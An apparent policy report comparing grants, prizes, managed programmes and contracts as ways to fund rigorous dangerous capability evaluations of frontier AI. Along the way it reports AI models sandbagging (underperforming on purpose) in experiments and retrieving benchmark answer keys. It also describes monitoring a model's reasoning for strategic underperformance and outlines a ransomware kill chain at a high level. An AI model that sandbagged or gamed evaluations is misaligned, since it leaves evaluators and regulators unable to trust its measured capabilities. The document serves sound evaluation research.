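# Funding a science of dangerous capability evaluation: grants, prizes, managed programmes and contracts compared

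## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what a science of them needs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause or enable severe harm. For example, it might test whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first.

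Companies and governments base decisions on the results of these evaluations. One prominent arrangement, described by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is the "if-then commitment". A developer agrees in advance to take a step, such as tightening security or pausing the training of stronger models, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Much of the appeal is that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can sign up to the same commitment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These decisions depend on tests that work, and Coefficient Giving doubts that current tests are mature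 enough.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation of cyberattack skills starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI model would make the difference. For example, a criminal gang that wants to hold a company's files for ransom has to find a way into the network, take over one machine, move from there to others, reach the files and encrypt them. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. If the gang can already get in by tricking an employee but lacks the skill to move between machines, a model that writes better phishing emails adds little, and the evaluation should test whether a model can move through a network.

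The evaluator next turns that skill into a task. A common choice is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The model might start from one compromised machine and have to retrieve a file from a guarded server. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open collection of such ranges, on which frontier systems already exploit real web vulnerabilities and move through networks that resemble a company's. Coefficient Giving has asked applicants for cyber tests that cover every stage of an attack, with scores tied to the abilities of particular attackers. It refers them to a scale from RAND, a US research institute, that runs from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies.

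The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. A model given only a chat window would perform well below its ability here. The evaluator gives it a command line, network-scanning software and ample computing power, and may also use a version without the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes these settings in its description of the system under test, along with the system's name and version.

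For scoring, Carro and colleagues separate the criterion, which is what counts as good performance, from the metric, which is the number used to measure it. The criterion here is skill at moving through a network, and the metric might be the share of runs in which the model brings back the file. Evaluators who confuse the two can't check whether the metric measures the criterion well. For instance, a model that gets through four of five machines and then stalls would score the same on this metric as one that never leaves the first.

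A success rate of 30% means little by itself, so evaluators want a human baseline: the measured performance of people on the same tasks under comparable conditions. Professionals show how the model compares with experts, and novices show whether it exceeds what the gang could manage alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series from a US nonprofit, builds a whole scale out of human baselines. METR's researchers estimate how long an expert takes over each task, *t*, and fit a logistic curve for the model's chance of success, which one can write as

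p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and *h* is the model's "time horizon".

Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold it wrote down earlier and, if the model has crossed it, adds safeguards or restricts access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these assessments concern what a model can do. They don't measure the risk, because how much harm follows also depends on who can access the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

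### Benchmarks, validity and uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated cyber benchmark, for example, cannot distinguish a model as capable as a good student from one as capable as an intelligence agency. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), updating a benchmark can take months, and evaluators then have to rerun older models, which weakens comparisons over time.

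Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. When it is high, models that score better on the test also perform better in the real domain. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives an example of poor construct validity in which a model recognises a benchmark and retrieves the answer key, so its score partly reflects skill at searching the web. The paper distinguishes this from ecological validity, which is how closely the test setting resembles real use. A cyber range with no security staff watching the logs could have low ecological validity even if the model earned every point without looking up any answers.

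In all these tests, the model works alone. An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. For the ransom gang, an evaluator could put novices on the same range and give the model to a randomly chosen half of them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a similar design that compared people using two different models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model further training. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either group would have compared with people without AI, which is the comparison usually needed for a misuse threshold.

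### Why a low score is hard to read

A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it found the answers somewhere. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to bring it out.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites an observation by the evaluator Apollo Research that models which fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. Chance can also hide a capability. A model that fails all of 20 runs on the cyber range could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, which would be useful to an attacker who can retry freely. The model may also be underperforming on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have seen this behaviour, known as sandbagging,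 in experiments.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities generally want an upper bound on what a determined user could get out of a model, whereas the average is enough for an ordinary product benchmark. Nobody knows how much elicitation effort is enough to find that bound, and Coefficient Giving lists the returns to further elicitation among its open questions. But evaluators can gather indirect evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how its staff, when testing OpenAI's GPT-5, had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions. The answers made METR more confident that the measured scores were not misleading. The method is sensible but works only if the developer cooperates and answers truthfully.

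### Who evaluates, and who relies on the results

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models and have the best access to them. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models. METR concentrates on autonomous work and the automation of AI research, while Apollo Research concentrates on models that deceive or scheme against their overseers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research.

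The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models for their governments. Under their earlier names, both tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their tools included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. Cybench came from Stanford, and universities build many of the public benchmarks. RAND contributes threat models and security studies. Newer organisations include the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which produced *AgentCyberRange*.

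*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, investors and insurers, as well as developers and regulators, as people who need results they can trust. Few of them can check those results. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about the field's independence as well as its science.

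### What a mature science would have

Before an insurer or a government could rely on these tests as it does on crash tests, the field would need at least validated tests, known error, replication, prediction methods, trained people and access to models. At the end of 2026, it has a little of each.

A test is validated when somebody has checked its scores against performance outside the test. Bengio and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks fail to measure the specific capability at issue and that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. *Open-World Evaluations* accepts that evaluations have always had flaws and argues that what matters is that they give a useful proxy for progress. That seems right for tracking progress, but it is less reassuring when a single test result decides whether a company may release a model.

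Known error means that evaluators can say how far off a result might be. METR's time horizons are a useful example because METR publishes so much about them. In January METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, and the measured doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March METR (2026) explained that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones, and that results grow more sensitive to such choices as the task set saturates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, then looked at the human baselines, which METR had treated as exactly known although some rest on a few attempts and others on guesswork. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves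 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single measurement, which is a problem for if-then thresholds because they depend on a single measurement.

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous outsider, could replicate METR's work because METR had released data and code. But much of the most important evidence isn't public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see a great deal and then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. But published test tasks can end up in the next model's training data, so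 Coefficient Giving asks benchmark makers to hold back a private set and report any gap between public and private scores.

Predicting what future models will do is further off. Coefficient Giving likens current evaluations to snapshots because evaluators can see what a model does today but struggle to forecast the next one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends a portfolio of separate measures, covering training inputs, profiles of several abilities, long realistic tasks and monitoring after release, and warns against averaging them into one score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

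For now, the field still needs people who understand both attacks and measurement, and AI models do not yet seem able to relieve the shortage by designing evaluations themselves. When METR had models propose new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was one trial at one organisation, and the result could soon be out of date.

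Those people also need access to models early enough for their findings to matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Funders cannot buy this access without the developer's agreement.

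### Ways to pay for it, and how to judge them

Funders can pay for the rest in several ways. A grant pays for research in advance without specifying the result. A prize pays afterwards, either to whoever meets a stated goal or in recognition of past work. In a managed programme, a manager picks the teams, sets milestones and can stop projects that perform poorly. Under a research contract, the funder orders a specified piece of work and can withhold payment or impose a penalty if the supplier fails to deliver. Core funding supports an organisation for several years and is not tied to one project.

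Funding instruments can be compared on three outcomes. Direction is which questions researchers take up, such as whether a team spends its year validating an existing cyber test or building another one. Quality is whether the results hold up, with errors that evaluators can state and outsiders can check. Talent is whether capable people enter the field, learn the craft and stay. An instrument can do well on one outcome and badly on another. For example, a prize for the hardest new cyber benchmark might steer many teams towards hard tasks within months but leave nobody employed to maintain the winning entry a year later.

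## Why evaluation work becomes shallow, and which funding rules prevent it

People who build evaluations need jobs, promotions and their next grant, and they mostly get them by publishing. One team might spend a year building a careful cyber range and get one paper out of it. Another could spend that year writing three sets of multiple-choice questions about hacking and publish a paper on each. If employers and funders count papers, the second team does better, whichever type of funding the teams received.

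### How careless methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, turned this worry into a computer simulation of 100 laboratories, all of them honest. The laboratories differ in effort, which stands for everything that makes a study rigorous and which takes time. In each round, a laboratory with effort *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100, starts a new study with probability

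h(e) = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

so careful laboratories start fewer studies. Each study tests a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the study supports it with probability W = 0.8. If it is false, the study wrongly supports it with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

which falls as effort rises. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

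At the end of the round, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one that has earned the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with small random changes.

Putting two levels of effort into these formulas shows where the pressure comes from. A hundred rounds is roughly a laboratory's lifetime.

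| | Careful laboratory (effort 75) | Careless laboratory (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| Chance of supporting a false hypothesis | 5% | 20% |
| Publishable results in 100 rounds | 8 | 20 |
| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes two and a half times as much as a careful one, so others are more likely to inherit its methods. Over a million rounds of the simulation, effort fell towards the minimum and false discoveries multiplied, although no laboratory chose to cut corners.

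Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. Journals published every replication, a replication earned half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, although more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful laboratories could now do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and ended up with the most credit, and new laboratories copied the top performers.

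Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over the period despite repeated complaints. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that researchers misunderstand statistics. The two say their conclusion holds only if negative results are harder to publish, lower effort raises output, or both.

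The condition about output clearly holds for AI evaluation, since a team that skips the human baseline finishes sooner. Other parts of the analogy are looser. Benchmarks have no exact equivalent of a false positive, and the closest is a test that doesn't measure the danger it is meant to measure. The field is also too young to have had many generations of students, so methods spread mainly when teams imitate well-known papers, which would speed up this selection. But a government that relies on a bad test may notice and stop using it. No one has measured how strong the selection is in AI evaluation.

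### When money follows rigour

The 2016 simulation had no funders. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added a funder. In this version, studies cost money, and in each round ten laboratories apply and the funder picks one.

When the funder chose the applicant with the most publications, false discoveries rose unchecked, as before. A pure lottery slowed the rise but led to the same result, because universities still hired by publication count and the lottery did nothing to counteract that. Funding the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate worked well, as did a lottery with an entry requirement. In many settings, excluding laboratories with false-positive rates above 30% cut the share of false findings in the literature by about 60% compared with an open lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016) had already proposed this kind of lottery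 in *Research Funding*, but their reason was that review panels cannot accurately rank the best proposals.

Encouragingly, funders can set a low bar. Checking that a proposal includes an error estimate and a validation plan is much easier than finding the most rigorous team in the field.

However, the simulated funder knows each laboratory's exact false-positive rate, while a real one has to judge from proposals written to please it. Rigour also takes no extra time in this version of the model, which makes the remedy look better than it is. When one grant paid for 85 studies instead of 10, early luck decided careers, and methods could eventually decay even if the funder backed only the most rigorous applicants. Preventing that decay then also required better peer review or wider publication of negative results. Without a funder that rewarded rigour, those reforms did little until review was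 nearly perfect or journals treated negative results almost like positive ones.

### How common weak benchmarks are

The quality of published benchmarks is better documented than the reasons for it. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but it seems unlikely that reviewers missed uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in most of the other 84%.

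Safety benchmarks look no better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had specified in advance. Some 79% reduce safety to a pass rate, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, reports that one metric name can refer to several different calculations. Releases of the benchmarks it lists rose sharply through 2023 and then slowed. Many of these benchmarks concern bias, toxic language or refusals, so the figures are only a rough guide to dangerous capability tests.

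Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults, such as wrong answer keys or missing software, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where graders often have to judge open-ended answers.

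The auditing agent also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings with lists of known faults in three benchmarks, 41% to 58% were strict matches. At least one list was incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings were real faults. None of the three benchmarks was for safety. But even if half the flagged safety tasks were false alarms, about a fifth of all the safety tasks audited would still have a major fault. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways audits of benchmark validity can fail.

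The faulty tasks also made models look weaker than they were. Removing flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous error when an evaluator wants an upper bound on its abilities.

A test can work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored a few dozen models' general capability on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely, so a developer could improve its "safety" scores on them by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues name grant-seeking as one cause, because researchers can present ordinary capability work as safety work when funders pay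 for safety. They did not measure how often this happens.

More capable models showed more dangerous knowledge on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, with correlations of 81% to 88%. Ren and colleagues did not count this as safetywashing, because a more capable model may really be more dangerous. But the correlation does create a problem of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). A biology test that ranks models almost exactly as a general exam does may lack discriminant validity, and a government that already has the exam results would learn little from it.

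### How quickly tests wear out

Careful tests also become outdated quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026, the model announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reached 97.6%. This rise took 14 months, less than half the length of a three-year grant.

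Part of the rise probably came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers, or about two in five of the original set. Humanity's Last Exam, another prominent test written by experts, also contained errors.

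ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments, lost its usefulness faster. Frontier models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Six months later, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra after changing two settings in the software that runs the test. Such settings can greatly affect the score. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

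Cyber tests age in the same way as these reasoning tests. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have encountered these vulnerabilities before, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new tasks may also be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Still, Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol on the new version, compared with 1.3 times as often on the original.

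*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks. It classed a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best and fifth-best models was small relative to the statistical error of that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated. The count is sensitive to how heavily the formula weights test size. Under a different weighting, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their ranking hardly changed. Age and small test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

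### What precision and baselines cost

Size matters because of sampling error. If a model's true success rate is *s* and the test has *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on a test with 40 tasks, and 2.5 points on a test with 400. Comparing two models combines the errors in both scores. If each model is tested on a separate sample of 40 tasks, their scores must differ by about 22 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 400 tasks each, the threshold is about 7 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows these margins. Using tasks that closely resemble each other widens them, because 40 variations on one puzzle provide much less information than 40 different puzzles.

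Writing more tasks costs money, but human baselines cost more. Suppose a cyber evaluation has 40 tasks, each of which takes an expert eight hours. Three experts attempt every task, at $150 an hour:

40 tasks × 3 experts × 8 hours × $150 = $144,000

A team with a $200,000 grant would have $56,000 left for everything else after paying experts for the baseline. If it omits the baseline, it can build another benchmark with the money saved, and it will probably still get published, as two-thirds of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed had no such comparison. The team may then have two papers to show for its grant instead of one. This is the same pressure as in the simulation.

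Raising the number of tasks to 400 would increase the cost of the expert baseline to $1.44 million. A cheaper design tests the model on all 400 tasks and the experts on a random 40. The model's score is still precise, and the less precise human score is often acceptable if the evaluator reports the error for both.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic reason to expect too little spending on evaluation. In their model, a task distinguishes models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest ones, so producers need authors with greater expertise as AI improves. A private producer pays the full cost but captures only a fraction of the benefit to everyone who relies on the scores, and so invests too little. The argument about shared benefits is standard and persuasive. However, they assume that costs rise ever more steeply, and their evidence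 that top experts are scarce comes from a single labour platform, micro1.

### Rules that can go with any money

A funder can attach conditions to a grant, a prize or a contract. The best known is advance registration, which requires evaluators to write down the threat model, the tasks, the number of runs, the limits on elicitation and the score that would count as crossing the threshold before testing starts. They can deposit a sealed, dated copy so that the tasks do not leak. Registration makes it harder for evaluators to stop elicitation once they have a convenient answer, or to choose the most striking of several metrics afterwards.

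The usual evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance. The fall suggests that earlier investigators had been picking favourable outcomes after seeing the data.

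It does not prove that registration caused the change, because other things in heart medicine changed around the same time. Ordinary care improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. Researchers may already have found the most effective drugs, and reporting standards became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a shift in the use of placebos, but they had no comparable group of unregistered trials from the same years.

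Results-blind review goes further, as in a registered report, where a journal reviews the question and method and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Funders can similarly make the final payment depend on completing the protocol, whatever the evaluation finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

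The weakness of this evidence is that researchers chose the format. Someone with a doubtful hypothesis has more to gain from guaranteed publication, and many of the registered reports were replications, which people often undertake because they distrust the original study. Replications do not explain the whole gap, since only half of the registered reports that were not replications had positive results. But riskier hypotheses could explain much of the rest. A funder could test the rule properly by imposing it on a random half of its grants.

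Both studies concern a bias towards positive results. In AI evaluation, evaluators can be tempted to produce either alarming scores, which attract attention, or reassuring ones, which please the developer that supplied the model. Registration limits both temptations, but it has to be quick, because a model would be out of date by the end of a six-month review. Evaluators can avoid this problem by registering a protocol for whichever model is newest on a given date.

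Paid replication looks weak in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation because nobody checks every finding several times, so some careless laboratories escape detection. Only a few evaluations decide whether a company may release a model, so a funder might make replication more effective by paying for an independent rerun of every one. Rerunning software is also cheaper than repeating a clinical trial, provided that the second team gets the code and access to the same model.

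Private test sets may not slow saturation, but they do provide a check on cheating. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they had only four private ones and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI, the benchmark's funder, could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant, but cheating would be expected to produce a difference in the opposite direction.

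Evaluators can report the error on a score with almost no extra work, and a funder can refuse to accept scores without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, could serve as a grant condition. Under the standard, evaluators should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they had, or explain why there is no baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found many details inconsistently reported and a few missing from all three. Voluntary disclosure may be getting worse. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall in the average score on an index of developers' transparency, from 58 to 40 over the index's past two releases. Grant conditions bind only grantees,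 though, and developers mostly pay for their own tests.

A retirement date helps prevent a test from staying in use after it has worn out. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise, expand or withdraw a test. Because progress has been irregular, a date works best alongside a trigger, such as the leading models' scores becoming statistically indistinguishable. The budget also needs money for a replacement, because without it the grantee has a strong incentive to keep promoting the old test.

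### The case for quick benchmarks

All these rules slow people down, and quick benchmarks have been useful. Shared tests helped make machine learning cumulative, because researchers could see whether a new method beat the old one on the same problems. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks but accept that they have exposed weaknesses in AI systems and advanced the field.

A crude test can also give an early warning. If a new model answers far more WMDP questions than the last one did, evaluators have grounds to commission an uplift study, even though WMDP cannot show that a novice could build a weapon. A test used this way needs to be cheap, frequent and roughly right. Even saturation can be informative. Akhtar and colleagues point out that top scores on a valid test may simply mean that models have mastered the task, which a government needs to know if the capability is dangerous.

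This defence is strong for tests that prompt further investigation, but much weaker when a low score on a quick benchmark is treated as proof of safety, because faulty tasks and poor elicitation both tend to lower scores. Funders could therefore require error estimates and elicitation settings from everyone, and pay for baselines, registration and independent reruns once a company or government intends to rely on a test to clear a model for release.

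## When economic theory favours a grant, a prize or a contract

A funder who has settled on rules for rigour still has to choose how to pay. Economic theory gives limited help with this choice. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, know of only two theoretical papers that compare funding instruments directly, and they call both stylised. But economists have a useful way of sorting research problems and have modelled some of the trade-offs.

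### Two questions about a research problem

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, start by asking whether researchers can capture enough of the value of their work, for example by selling the result, and whether the funder can specify the result in advance. The answers give four cases.

| | The funder can specify the result | The funder cannot specify the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers can capture the value** | Research contract | Patent |
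| **Researchers cannot, or should not, capture the value** | Prize | Grant |

Contracts suit defence, where one large customer can describe what it wants and penalise a supplier that fails to deliver. Patents let inventors profit from something no customer thought to order. Prizes suit clear goals that the market neglects. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and won by Andrew Wiles in 1997.

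Grants suit research that has neither a market nor a clear goal. The leukaemia drug Gleevec earned Novartis $4.65 billion in 2015, but it depended on publicly funded studies from the 1960s to the 1980s, most done before anyone had thought of such a treatment. A company that paid for those studies would have taken a large risk and helped its competitors for free. Azoulay and Li give two more reasons to prefer grants: some researchers cannot pay their own costs up front, and some investments, such as training and shared equipment, serve many projects at once.

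Patents matter little for dangerous capability evaluations, because exclusive rights over a safety test would restrict who could run it. Esposito and Zhang argue that the producers of tests capture only a fraction of the benefit, and this varies little across the field. So the choice between a grant, a prize and a contract depends mostly on whether the funder can specify the result. If it can, it still has to choose between a contract, which requires it to pick the supplier beforehand, and a prize, which is open to teams it has never heard of.

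### What a well-specified goal requires

In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. The rules that Netflix (2006) published left little room for argument. Entrants received more than 100 million ratings, on a scale from one to five stars, and had to predict another 2.8 million that the company had withheld. The score was the root mean squared error:

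RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Netflix's software scored 0.9525 on the test that counted, so a winner needed 90% of that, or 0.8572.

The rules also made it hard to tune an entry to the test. Netflix divided the withheld ratings into two parts and did not reveal which ratings were in each. It published each entry's score on one part and used the other to choose the winner. Teams had to wait a week between submissions. Winners had to show the judges their source code and explain their method publicly. More than 2,000 teams entered, according to Azoulay and Li, and in July 2009 one of them reached 0.8567, about 20 minutes ahead of a rival.

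Netflix could write such precise rules because it already had the withheld ratings. It didn't know how to predict them, but it could check predictions against them.

Even so, the goal became outdated. Netflix used two algorithms from earlier in the contest but never the winning one, explaining that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" (Techdirt, *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million Challenge*). Customers had also started streaming films, and *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that data on what they watched had shown the company better ways to help them choose than predicting star ratings.

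### Who bears the risk

Suppose ten equally good teams each spend $400,000 chasing one prize. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, so entering pays on average only if

prize ÷ 10 > $400,000, or prize > $4 million

Nine of the ten teams will still lose $400,000, and all ten have to raise the money before anyone knows who will win. Many university groups and small nonprofits could not raise that much. Entrants to the Netflix Prize had to supply their own computers, but an evaluation team might also have to pay experts to provide a human baseline.

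This calculation assumes that somebody wins. If each team independently has a 30% chance of reaching the goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the break-even prize rises to about $4.12 million. The funder would pay $4 million on average (97% of $4.12 million). Ten grants of $400,000 would also cost $4 million and give the same 97% chance of success.

A prize saves the funder no money if the entrants care only about their average winnings. It moves risk from the funder to the teams, and teams that dislike risk will want a larger prize to compensate. With a grant, the funder bears the risk that the team fails or, once paid, doesn't try very hard. With a contract, the supplier bears the risk of going over budget or failing to deliver, but not the risk that a rival finishes first.

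Prizes look better when the funder doesn't know which teams to back, or when entrants want something other than money. Both seem to have been true of the Netflix contest. One team spent more than 2,000 hours on an 8.43% improvement, according to a blog post by the software company MathWorks. That entry won a $50,000 interim prize, or less than $25 an hour. Curiosity, reputation or an employer's salary presumably made up the difference. An evaluation prize could attract people in the same way, but even enthusiastic entrants would need funding for a few hundred thousand dollars of expert time.

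### Judging proposals and judging finished work

Grant reviewers judge a project before it is done, whereas prize judges see the result. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argue in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* that this difference changes which projects researchers choose.

In their example, an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. Of the researchers in the field, 70% are sure there is none and 30% are equally sure there is. Anyone the result proves wrong values what they learned at 1, and everyone else values it at 0. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of her colleagues, so she values the finished experiment at 0.7. But she needs a grant first. If reviewers go by what they expect to learn themselves, they value her proposal at 0, because each of them is sure that the experiment will confirm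 what they already think. If they go by what they expect the whole field to learn, the average is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model's reassuringly low score on a biology test is due to weak elicitation. Reviewers who trust the score will expect a rerun to confirm it, so they will see little point in funding one. A prize for raising the score would pay the evaluator if the suspicion proved right. A funder that prefers grants could ask reviewers how much the result would change the field's opinion, but this helps only if the field is divided. If nearly everyone trusts the score, reviewers will expect the rerun to change few minds.

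This is a mathematical argument, and there is little direct evidence for it. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compared research funded by five project grants with research funded by three Spinoza prizes, a Dutch award. The grant proposals contained risky elements, but only ones that could fail without endangering the project. Researchers said in interviews that they wrote proposals this way because of selective peer review. Eight awards are too few to establish how common this is.

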